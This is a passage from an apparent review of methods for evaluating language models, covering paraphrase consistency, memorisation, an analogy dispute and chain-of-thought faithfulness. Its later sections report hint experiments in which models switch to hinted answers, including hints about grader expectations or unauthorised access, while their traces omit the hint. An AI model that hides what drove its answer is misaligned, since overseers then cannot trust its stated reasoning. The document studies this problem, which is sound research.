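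Invariance can also mislead, because a model that answers yes to everything agrees with itself on every pair. If a model says yes with probability q whatever the question, two of its answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 82% when q is 0.9. Jiang and Zhai correct for this:

κ = (invariance − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means the answers agree no more often than they would from this bias alone, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. GPT-4.1's invariance of 67.3% corresponds to a κ of 0.30.

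### How much of the inconsistency comes from the wording?

A model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, so Jiang and Zhai sent each original prompt twice and measured how often the two answers agreed. The table compares this agreement rate with invariance across all nine lengths.

| Model | Same prompt twice | Original and equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4% | 87.9% |
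| GPT-5 mini | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after GRPO training | 93.7% | 73.3% |

GPT-5 mini gave different answers to 33% of the reworded pairs and 25% of the identical pairs, so most of its inconsistency would probably have appeared without any rewording. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 12% and 4%, which is much clearer evidence that the wording mattered. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives only a rough estimate of the effect of rewording, because answers to the reworded prompt may be more or less consistent from run to run than answers to the original.

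The last row of the table shows why resampling cannot replace paraphrase. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made Qwen3.5-9B's answers far more consistent when the same prompt was repeated, but improved consistency less when the prompt was reworded. A researcher who had only resampled the trained model would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

Jiang and Zhai also tested the parts of the rewording separately. Shuffling the comparisons alone changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by at most 1.4 points. Turning all the comparisons round as well lowered their accuracy by another 9 and 11 points. When the items said "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered yes 78% of the time although half the right answers were no. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to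 86.2%. A paraphrase test that uses a single pair of words can therefore rank models in an order that another pair would reverse.

### Longer lists and a shortcut

The GPT and Qwen models in those comparisons did little or no reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 did much better when it reasoned first. With up to 1,024 people, its invariance averaged 79.2% with no reasoning and 99.4% at high effort, where its accuracy was almost perfect on both versions. In a separate test with 2,048 people, its accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original versions but 65.0% on the equivalent ones, and its invariance was 67.0%.

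The failure at 2,048 people cannot be attributed to the length of the list alone, because the rewording changed as well. In the shorter items, the program reversed a run of neighbouring comparisons at one end of the line, but at 2,048 people it reversed comparisons scattered through the whole line. GPT-5.4 still did well on the original versions, so length alone seems to have done limited harm, but the test cannot show whether scattered rewording would have caused the same failure in a shorter list.

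The questions also allow a shortcut. In the item about Dana, Ruth and Maya, Dana appears in only one comparison, as the older person. A model that knows the comparisons form a single chain can conclude from that sentence alone that Dana is the oldest. The shortcut also works with 2,048 people, because every question is about the two ends of the line. A right answer therefore does not show that the model followed a long chain of comparisons, and the model may get a question wrong only because it failed to find or interpret one sentence.

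### When the scoring is at fault

A change of format can also make a right answer look wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of questions. They put each question into 12 templates that varied the instructions and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. They first scored multiple-choice questions by a common method, which takes the option with the highest log probability as the answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether its written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

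The ranking of models became more stable too. Across pairs of templates, the average correlation between rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. One likely reason is that in some templates the model would have started its answer with other words, so the listed options had a low total probability. Automatic scoring can still work well. On the MATH problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the model judge's.

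These findings concern average accuracy, which can stay steady even when the answers to individual questions change. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, independently for each template. Its answers would change constantly, but the standard deviation of its overall accuracy would be only about 1.4 points. When people checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set, the model was either always right or always wrong across all 12 templates on 73% of the questions, and on only 52% of the science questions from GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal variation, but whether the model was right changed between templates on about a quarter of all the questions checked and nearly half of the GPQA ones.

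Rigid scoring therefore explains much of the variation in average scores, but less of the inconsistency on single questions. The results of Faghih and colleagues are consistent with this. They had four models grade the factual answers and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, yet they still found that averages were stable while results on single questions often changed.

### The dispute over analogies

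Altered items raise a different problem, which became the subject of a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), by the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of problem: digit matrices, letter strings, verbal analogies and stories. A letter-string problem might say that "a b c d" changes to "a b c e" and ask for the matching change to "i j k l". Most people answer "i j k m". GPT-3 scored above the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string problem, without any training on the task.

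Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing solutions to similar puzzles from its training data. They gave it problems based on unfamiliar alphabets, and its performance fell significantly while people's remained high.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) took the idea further with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They called an alphabet "fictional" if it had between 2 and 20 letters out of place or used symbols instead of letters. For example, if "e" and "m" trade places, "a b c d" changes to "a b c m", and "i j k l" changes to "i j k e". The rule is still to replace the last letter with its successor, but a memorised answer is wrong.

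As a control, they had 263 people solve a mix of original and altered problems, to find out whether the new alphabets simply made the task harder for everyone. As a second control, they checked that the models understood the alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one, and the models usually answered correctly.

On the simplest problems, people still did well with the new alphabets, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that in Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string work, 136 people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. The contrast was weaker on more complex problems, where both people and models did badly even with the ordinary alphabet.

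In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new alphabets add a separate demand for precise counting, a known weakness of language models, because the model has to locate a letter in an unfamiliar list to find its successor. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used mainly to look up the positions of letters. It then did about as well as people (p = 0.496 for the difference), whereas without code it did significantly worse. Its mistakes also resembled people's, in that 46% followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

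However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of counting. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only the answer, at temperature 0. With code, it usually wrote out its reasoning first, at temperature 1, and the researchers reran it whenever it did not give a definite answer. The reasoning may have helped as much as the code did. The code condition also had only 120 problems, which could have been too few to detect a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people.

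Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name a letter's neighbours in the puzzles' alphabets, which weakens the counting explanation too. But a puzzle may require several such steps, and a model that usually gets one step right could still get the whole puzzle wrong.

Lewis and Mitchell later reported results that counting does not obviously explain. In the digit matrices, the missing number had always been in the bottom-right corner. When they moved the gap elsewhere, people's accuracy stayed the same and the models' fell sharply. When they replaced the digits with symbols, neither people's accuracy nor the models' changed much. Memorised digits therefore cannot explain the models' success on the matrices, but the models did depend on the layout. Moving the gap may add an auxiliary demand of its own, because the missing number no longer comes at the end, where a model trained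 to continue text would produce it.

Webb and colleagues are right that failing on a strange alphabet does not prove an inability to reason by analogy. But Lewis and Mitchell showed that these models' success on the original problems was a poor guide to their performance on close variants, while people had no such trouble. Lewis and Mitchell tested models from 2022 to early 2024 and left models trained to reason for future work. Those models write out a trace before answering, which is closer to the conditions in which GPT-4 matched people, so they may not show the same large drops.

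### GSM-Symbolic and irrelevant information

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which generates new versions of GSM8K school maths problems by changing details such as names and numbers. Some versions include a clause that is irrelevant to the answer. Faghih and colleagues summarise its results as showing that performance varies widely after minor changes like these.

The changes test different things. Suppose the original problem is "Omar buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils. How many pencils does he have?" Changing Omar to Lena is close to a paraphrase, and the answer is still 24. If each box holds 17 pencils instead, the method is the same but the arithmetic is harder, so a lower score may reflect calculation errors rather than memorisation. If 5 of the pencils are described as shorter than the rest, the answer is still 24, but the model has to ignore an irrelevant detail.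 Someone used to school problems might suspect that the 5 matters.

In other tests, similar changes have affected newer models less than they affected the models in those 2024 results. GPT-4.1 lost an average of about four points on reworded GSM8K problems, and that average includes some faulty paraphrases. Jiang and Zhai tested the effect of irrelevant information by adding comparisons about other people to their items, until there were as many irrelevant comparisons as relevant ones. With reasoning effort set to the minimum, GPT-5's invariance on lists of up to 256 people fell only from 92.9% to 89.8%. GPT-5 mini's average score also hardly changed, but this was because the extra comparisons turned 14.8% of its answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right.

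### Using paraphrase to detect memorised items

If a model has memorised a test question, it should do best when the wording is close to the original. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in tests that ask a model to turn a question into SQL, a database query language. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and a program ranked them by how many changes it would take to turn the original's grammatical structure into the paraphrase's.

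On Spider, a test from 2018, all six models lost more than ten points of accuracy on the most distant paraphrases, but on BIRD, from 2023, their accuracy barely changed. On two tests from 2019, the models lost little or no accuracy on close paraphrases and clearly more on distant ones. Safarzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' training data included the older tests.

Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the decline on Spider. In a check of 100 questions, people judged more than 85% of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals, and this share did not vary systematically with distance. The age of the tests is weaker evidence, because the four tests may also differ in other ways, such as question style. All six models were also released after BIRD, so their training data may include that test too.

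A model that gets a question right and a reworded version wrong has not necessarily memorised the original. Suppose a model has never seen a test and has a 70% chance of getting each question right, whatever the wording. After rewording, it will get wrong 30% of the questions it first got right, and a researcher who looked only at those questions might conclude that it had memorised the originals. But it will also get right 70% of the questions it first got wrong, so its overall accuracy will not change. Faghih and colleagues found changes in both directions and warn that sensitivity to wording can look like memorisation. A net loss in accuracy that grows with distance from the original, as on Spider, is better evidence of memorisation.

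Altered items can provide a more direct test, because the researcher can check which wrong answer the model gives. If "e" and "m" have traded places in the alphabet and a model still answers "i j k m", it may be reciting the familiar solution or may have ignored the new alphabet. Random errors would seldom produce that answer.

### Stable answers can be stably wrong

Sometimes rewording changes very little. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored memories about a user distort a model's answers, for instance by making it endorse the user's beliefs when the question calls for an objective reply. They reworded 50 queries for each type of failure. The rate of undue agreement stayed at 52% for GPT-5.2 and at 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the test for irrelevant memories appearing in answers, the failure rate moved from 36% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from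 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Pulipaka and colleagues reasonably conclude that the failures do not depend on particular phrases. But the same overall rate does not mean that the same queries failed. GPT-5.2 failed on 26 of 50 queries with each wording, so the result could have changed on as many as 48 of them. Gemini 3 Pro failed on every query in both wordings, so U was zero, invariance was perfect, and every pair belonged to D.

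GPT-5.4's results at 2,048 people show that invariance can mislead a researcher who compares settings. Going from low to high effort lowered its invariance from 82.5% to 67.0%, but raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 94.0% on the original versions and from 53.0% to 65.0% on the equivalent ones. These figures imply that it got both versions wrong on about a third of the pairs at low effort and about 4% at high effort. More reasoning made its answers less consistent largely because the model corrected only one version of many pairs.

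A model can give stable, correct answers by relying on a flaw in the test items. An early version of Jiang and Zhai's program listed the names in the same order as the people in the line, so the answer could be read from the list. A copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained on those items scored at least 99% at every length, on both the original and equivalent versions. When the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62.3% and 66.1%, about five points above the model without that training. Reversing the comparisons had not exposed the problem because it left the names in the same order.

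## Does a written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

If the retrained Qwen3.5-9B had written out its reasoning on the flawed items, the trace might have shown that it was relying on the order of the names. The trace might instead have described a careful comparison of neighbours that the model never used to reach its answer.

### Valid, needed and faithful

A trace is valid if each step follows from the question and the steps before it. The answer depends on the trace if a different trace would have led to a different answer. The trace is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach the answer.

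A trace can have some of these properties without the others. A model that names whoever the text mentions first can still write a valid argument from Dana to Ruth to Maya, but the trace is unfaithful. If a model takes "older" to mean "born later", says so in its trace and answers "Maya", the trace is invalid but faithful. If the prompt mentions that a professor favours "Maya", a model may write a slanted argument for Maya and then follow it. The answer then depends on the trace, but the trace doesn't mention the professor's opinion.

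Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a stricter standard. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the trace must disclose every critical cause. They also list soundness, but say it is not strictly required because a model can itself reason badly. This matters for research on capacities, where researchers want a faithful record of bad reasoning.

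### How a model can answer without writing the steps

A model produces each token by passing the text through a stack of layers, which perform many calculations in parallel. One pass can include a short chain of inferences. A trace is a single sequence of text, and Barez and colleagues argue that it can capture at most one of several routes by which the model reaches its answer.

They cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a table of remembered sums with features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying. That description was wrong, although it is not quite a reasoning trace because the model gave it after answering. Models can also correct mistakes without writing down the correction. In another of their examples, a model writes in its trace that the longest side of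 a triangle is 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter.

A model may be able to reach the same answer in more than one way. So if a researcher deletes a step from the chain of thought and the answer stays the same, the model may still have used that step the first time.

However, a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. In a long calculation, it has to store intermediate results, and it can do this in the trace because it reads back what it has written.

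### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. With the invented item, a model fails if it switches from "Dana" to "Maya" when told that a professor believes the answer is "Maya", but its trace discusses only the ages.

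Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they always put the right answer in the same position among the options. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, that their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that they never mentioned the order in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

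*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond at temperature 0. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Among the models, Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. The rate varied almost as much across kinds of hint. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which moved the favoured answer to first place and so added no text for a trace to mention.

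| What the hint tells the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The results also depend on how the traces are judged. Young's other method accepted any trace that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to three judging models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6% and ranked Qwen3.5-27B first, with 98.9%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's judgments put that model seventh, with 68.3%. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A key phrase shows only that the trace mentions the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning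 relied on the professor's opinion.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Because any of these could have affected the result, neither figure establishes DeepSeek-R1's general rate of faithfulness.

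Some of the apparent failures to mention a hint may come from runs in which the hint had no effect. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, through a hosted service where repeated runs may differ even at temperature 0. A model that alternates between two answers will sometimes switch to the hinted one by chance, and a trace that leaves out the hint is then not omitting anything that affected the answer.

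In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Researchers who can see only a commercial model's final reply may therefore miss most of the acknowledgements in its trace.

### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests misclassify incomplete traces as unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out most of what happened inside the model. They replicated the usual result on three small models, whose traces omitted the hint in at least 80% of cases. Then they replaced each of those traces with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one kind of hint. The answers that changed had therefore depended on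 traces that the hint test counted as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava also adapted pass@k to measure the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a professor's hint, this score approached 0.9 at k = 16. They interpret the rise as a sign that the traces were incomplete reports of the model's reasoning. But like pass@k, the score can become high even when each trace has a low chance of success. If every trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the score at k = 16 would already be 0.89. With two other kinds of hint the score barely rose, which Zaman and Srivastava see as evidence that the mentions were not due to chance. But the score would also barely rise if each trace had a very low chance of mentioning those hints.

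Their strongest evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can act. It can influence the answer directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, hinted trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

The "hinted trace" is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability of "Maya" is 0.05 at first. If adding only the professor's opinion raises it to 0.15, the direct effect is 0.10. If swapping in only the hinted trace raises it to 0.65, the indirect effect is 0.60. With the professor hint, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect on all three sets of questions, even though their traces did not mention the hint.

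So those traces did affect the answers. But a trace that states its conclusion will almost always pull the answer towards that conclusion, and an indirect effect does not make the trace an accurate account of how the answer was reached. A researcher who read only the argument for Maya would still be wrong about why the model chose her. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of a trace false, but the omitted factor may be the one that decided the answer, as Barez and colleagues point out.

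### Changing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the question the same and changed the trace. The table shows their four tests applied to the earlier problem about Omar, who buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils. The model's full trace might read "There are 4 boxes. Each holds 6 pencils. 4 × 6 = 24."

| Test | Text that replaces the trace | What the model does next | What the result suggests |
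|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | "There are 4 boxes." | Answers at once | 24: it did not need the later steps |
| Added mistake | "There are 4 boxes. Each holds 7 pencils." | Continues the trace, then answers | 28: it followed the trace |
| Paraphrase | "Omar has 4 boxes, with 6 pencils in each." | Continues the trace, then answers | 24: the exact wording did not matter |
| Filler | "... ... ..." | Answers at once | 24: it did not need the content |

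The experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model's answers with and without the trace differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time. Filler text in place of the trace did not raise accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, so the benefit seems to have come from the content of the steps.

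How much the model's answers depended on the traces did not correspond to how much the traces improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the traces raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on them more than they did on any other set except AQuA. Traces can correct many answers while making about as many others wrong.

A changed answer is a crude measure, and log probability gives a finer one. *LIFT* (2025) scores step i of a trace by how much the answer's log probability drops when the researcher removes that step and everything after it:

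score of step i = log P(answer | question, full trace) − log P(answer | question, steps before i)

If a trace raises Model A's probability for "Dana" from 0.55 to 0.99, the score of its first step is about 0.59. A test based only on whether the answer changed would show no effect, because Model A's answer is "Dana" either way.

The added-mistake test has a more serious ambiguity. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted one error in a trace, cut off the rest and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They treat a recovery, where the model still answers correctly, as evidence that the trace did not determine the answer, but a model can also recover by noticing the error and correcting it, which requires using the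 trace. They used a judging model to separate explicit corrections from silent recoveries, but the share of recoveries classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

Jia and Mu conclude that task difficulty matters far more than the kind of error, but their own figures complicate this. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading statements in words did so at most about 24% of the time. Harder items also give a model more chances to make mistakes unrelated to the planted error, although the continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted words.

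In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Deleting a sentence changed o4-mini's answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time when the task was to judge whether reviews were positive. OpenAI hides o4-mini's reasoning trace, so the sentences deleted for that model presumably came from the explanation in its reply.

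The result for Kimi-K2.5 shows why a low rate of changed answers is hard to interpret. On GSM8K, the model got 2% of the problems right when told to answer directly and 96% with written reasoning, yet deleting a sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty infer that the steps are interchangeable. A simpler explanation may be that the trace repeats itself, or that the model can rebuild a missing step from the steps around it. In either case, deleting one sentence would rarely change the answer, even though the answer depends heavily on the whole trace.

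### When does the answer settle?

A researcher can also look for the point at which the model's answer becomes fixed, without changing the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in three ways with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity at many points in each trace. They also interrupted the model and made it answer, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated an answer.

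On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference in how fast the probe and Gemini improved. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, so on the harder questions the text kept pace with the model's internal state. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

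An early answer may be only a first guess. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that models could often give the right answer to an arithmetic problem before reasoning, but then lost it partway through the trace and settled on an answer only near the end.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each trace after every sentence and forced an answer, to find the sentence that most raised the model's confidence in its answer. That sentence often came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Much of the later text read like doubt and rechecking but didn't change the answer. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers after that sentence, but in 61% when they kept only the text up to that point and altered 20%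 of its numbers. Altering 50% of the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so that text had some effect.

A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer may only be detecting the next word, because the model's internal activity has to contain a name just before the model writes it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two possibilities by choosing points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. Their probes identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In the invented item, a probe that detected "Ruth" halfway through the trace might only have picked up the next word.

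That doesn't explain away all early answers. In a different set-up, with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much more easily than the next mention. They cannot tell what reversed the result, because the model, task and type of probe all changed at once. Probes at the end of a trace give weaker evidence. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that they may pick up information copied from the text the model has just written, so their agreement with the trace does not show that the stated reason came first.

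A firmer test is to remove the internal signal and see whether the answer changes. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the signal for the answer changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases for one 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for internal features, which roughly correspond to concepts, that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace. The amount of overlap hardly predicted how much the answer's probability fell when they removed the shared features. In a case study, some of the concepts that mattered most never appeared in the written trace.

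### Testing the tests

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how the model actually reasoned. Without one, nobody can tell whether a test of faithfulness is accurate.

In 2026, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Ana Marasović and Mor Geva built tasks in which the model's output reveals what it must have computed. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, explain that the cases where the computation is known come from questions the model answers correctly outright and from responses that follow a wrong hint. If only the hint could explain a wrong answer, the model must have used it. The researcher can then check whether a faithfulness test classifies the trace correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*.

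*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this important validation but warns that the known answers are specific to particular tasks. A test that fails on planted hints might do better on long calculations, where the question is whether the model used the written steps. The reverse is also possible, so researchers would need to validate a test on items like the ones they want to study.

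Pan and Pan examine a separate problem, which is that many studies keep only the traces that led to a correct answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls this "standard practice". Let C be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly, and let A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after the researcher edits a step. Keeping only correct answers then shifts the measured faithfulness by:

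shift = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive if the model responds properly to edits more often on problems it gets right than on problems it gets wrong. Pan and Pan gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems with known intermediate steps, and it answered 51.5% correctly. It responded properly to the edits on 50.7% of all the problems and on 58.1% of those it answered correctly, a shift of 7.4 points. The rate on the problems it got wrong must have been about 43%. All four models that made errors showed a positive shift, though only two of the shifts were significant on their own.

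The formula holds for any test of this kind, but it is less clear that the experiment tests faithfulness. Pan and Pan presented the edited problem as a fresh task instead of editing the model's own trace, and they counted a right answer as a proper response. A model that is good at a certain kind of sum will tend to get both versions right, so skill alone could produce a shift.

Other studies select their traces differently. Jia and Mu kept only items that the model had first answered correctly. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a trace. The last two selections are nearly opposite, so their results cannot be combined into one estimate of how often traces matter.

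### Are traces more informative on hard items?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. They surveyed 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, using GPT-4o to classify them from excerpts, and found that 21.7% relied on traces as an account of the model's internal computation. They want researchers to verify a trace before treating it as such an account. In the 2026 version of their paper, which first appeared in 2025, they acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's objection but maintain that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still a danger.

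The other main reply is that a model has to use its trace when a problem is too hard to solve without one. Much of the evidence supports this, including the contrast between MMLU and GPQA Diamond in DeepSeek-R1 and the rise in carried-over errors in Gemma-2-9B. Lanham and colleagues also varied difficulty directly by giving models sums of 2 to 16 numbers. Reasoning changed a model's answers more often on the longer sums, and less often in larger models given the same sums. Barez and colleagues themselves accept that traces may be more faithful on hard tasks, because the written reasoning is part of the computation.

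However, difficulty depends on the model, and many items in cognitive tests are short. A newer model may solve in a single pass an item that an older model had to work through, which makes the newer model's trace weaker evidence of how it reached the answer. Scalena and colleagues also found that how early an answer settled depended more on the model family than on the task, so a researcher can't assume that a model needed its trace to solve a hard item.

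It is better to check each item by running it many times with reasoning and many times without, and then with filler in place of the trace. If the model succeeds only with the real trace, the trace's content helped produce the answer. Even then, the trace may leave out something that shaped it, as the argument for Maya left out the professor. Removing the suspected influence and running the item again would show whether it mattered, even if the trace doesn't mention it.

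## What can a reasoning trace show that an answer cannot?

A trace can be useful even if it leaves out part of what produced the answer. Each step is still right or wrong, and a program can often check the steps one at a time.

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because every step is easy to check. A stack of n disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the last peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve the puzzle with seven disks, which needs at least 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct and its 23rd was illegal. The output then listed 40 more moves and ended by stating that all the disks had reached the last peg. Grading only the answer would record a failure,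 but the list of moves also shows that the model followed the right procedure for a while and continued after its first error without detecting it.

*LEAD* (2026) asks the model for the resulting position as well as the move, which separates two kinds of error. A model that picks the wrong disk has misapplied the strategy, while one that picks the right disk but writes down the wrong position has lost track of the puzzle. In the second case, its next move may still be sensible for the position it wrote down.

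### The case for grading the steps

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that researchers should judge reasoning by its process, because a model can reach a right answer without reasoning. For example, a model can name a fallacy from memory, and it needs little more than the association between "people" and "populated areas" to answer a question about where to go to find people. They define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the model has found so far. Since a single pass through the model leaves little room for such a search, they look for it in the written steps.

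They grade the evidence for a claim about reasoning by what the researcher has checked. At level 0 there are only answers. Level 1 adds traces that nobody has checked, which they still consider weak evidence. At level 2 the researcher verifies the steps and reports two scores over the N traces:

step validity rate = (1/N) Σ_j (valid steps in trace j / all steps in trace j)

verified solution rate = (traces with no invalid step) / N

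Suppose a model writes ten traces of 20 steps each, and ten of the 200 steps are invalid. The step validity rate is 95% however the invalid steps are distributed. But the verified solution rate is zero if each trace contains one of them, and 90% if all ten are in the same trace.

Nwadike and colleagues say that researchers should check a trace's steps and also test its faithfulness by editing steps that ought to matter, much as Lanham and colleagues did. They think researchers should measure and improve imperfect faithfulness rather than ignore traces because of it. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, and regard a language model's judgment of a step as weaker evidence.

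The verified solution rate gives a model no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones, suggests that this matters. Both kinds were right 96% to 99% of the time when their traces contained no detected failure. When a trace contained at least one, the reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as the instruction-tuned models on tasks that reward step-by-step work, although on one set of visual puzzles they did so only 23.0% of the time. The study calls this recovery, but it must also include cases where the failure never affected the answer. To learn whether a model corrects itself, a researcher has to find the first error and check whether the trace returns to it.

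### A right answer from an unintended rule

Many cognitive tests have no list of moves to check, but a researcher can ask for the rule behind an answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, the grid puzzles from Mitchell's keynote. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The 480 test grids cover 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside.

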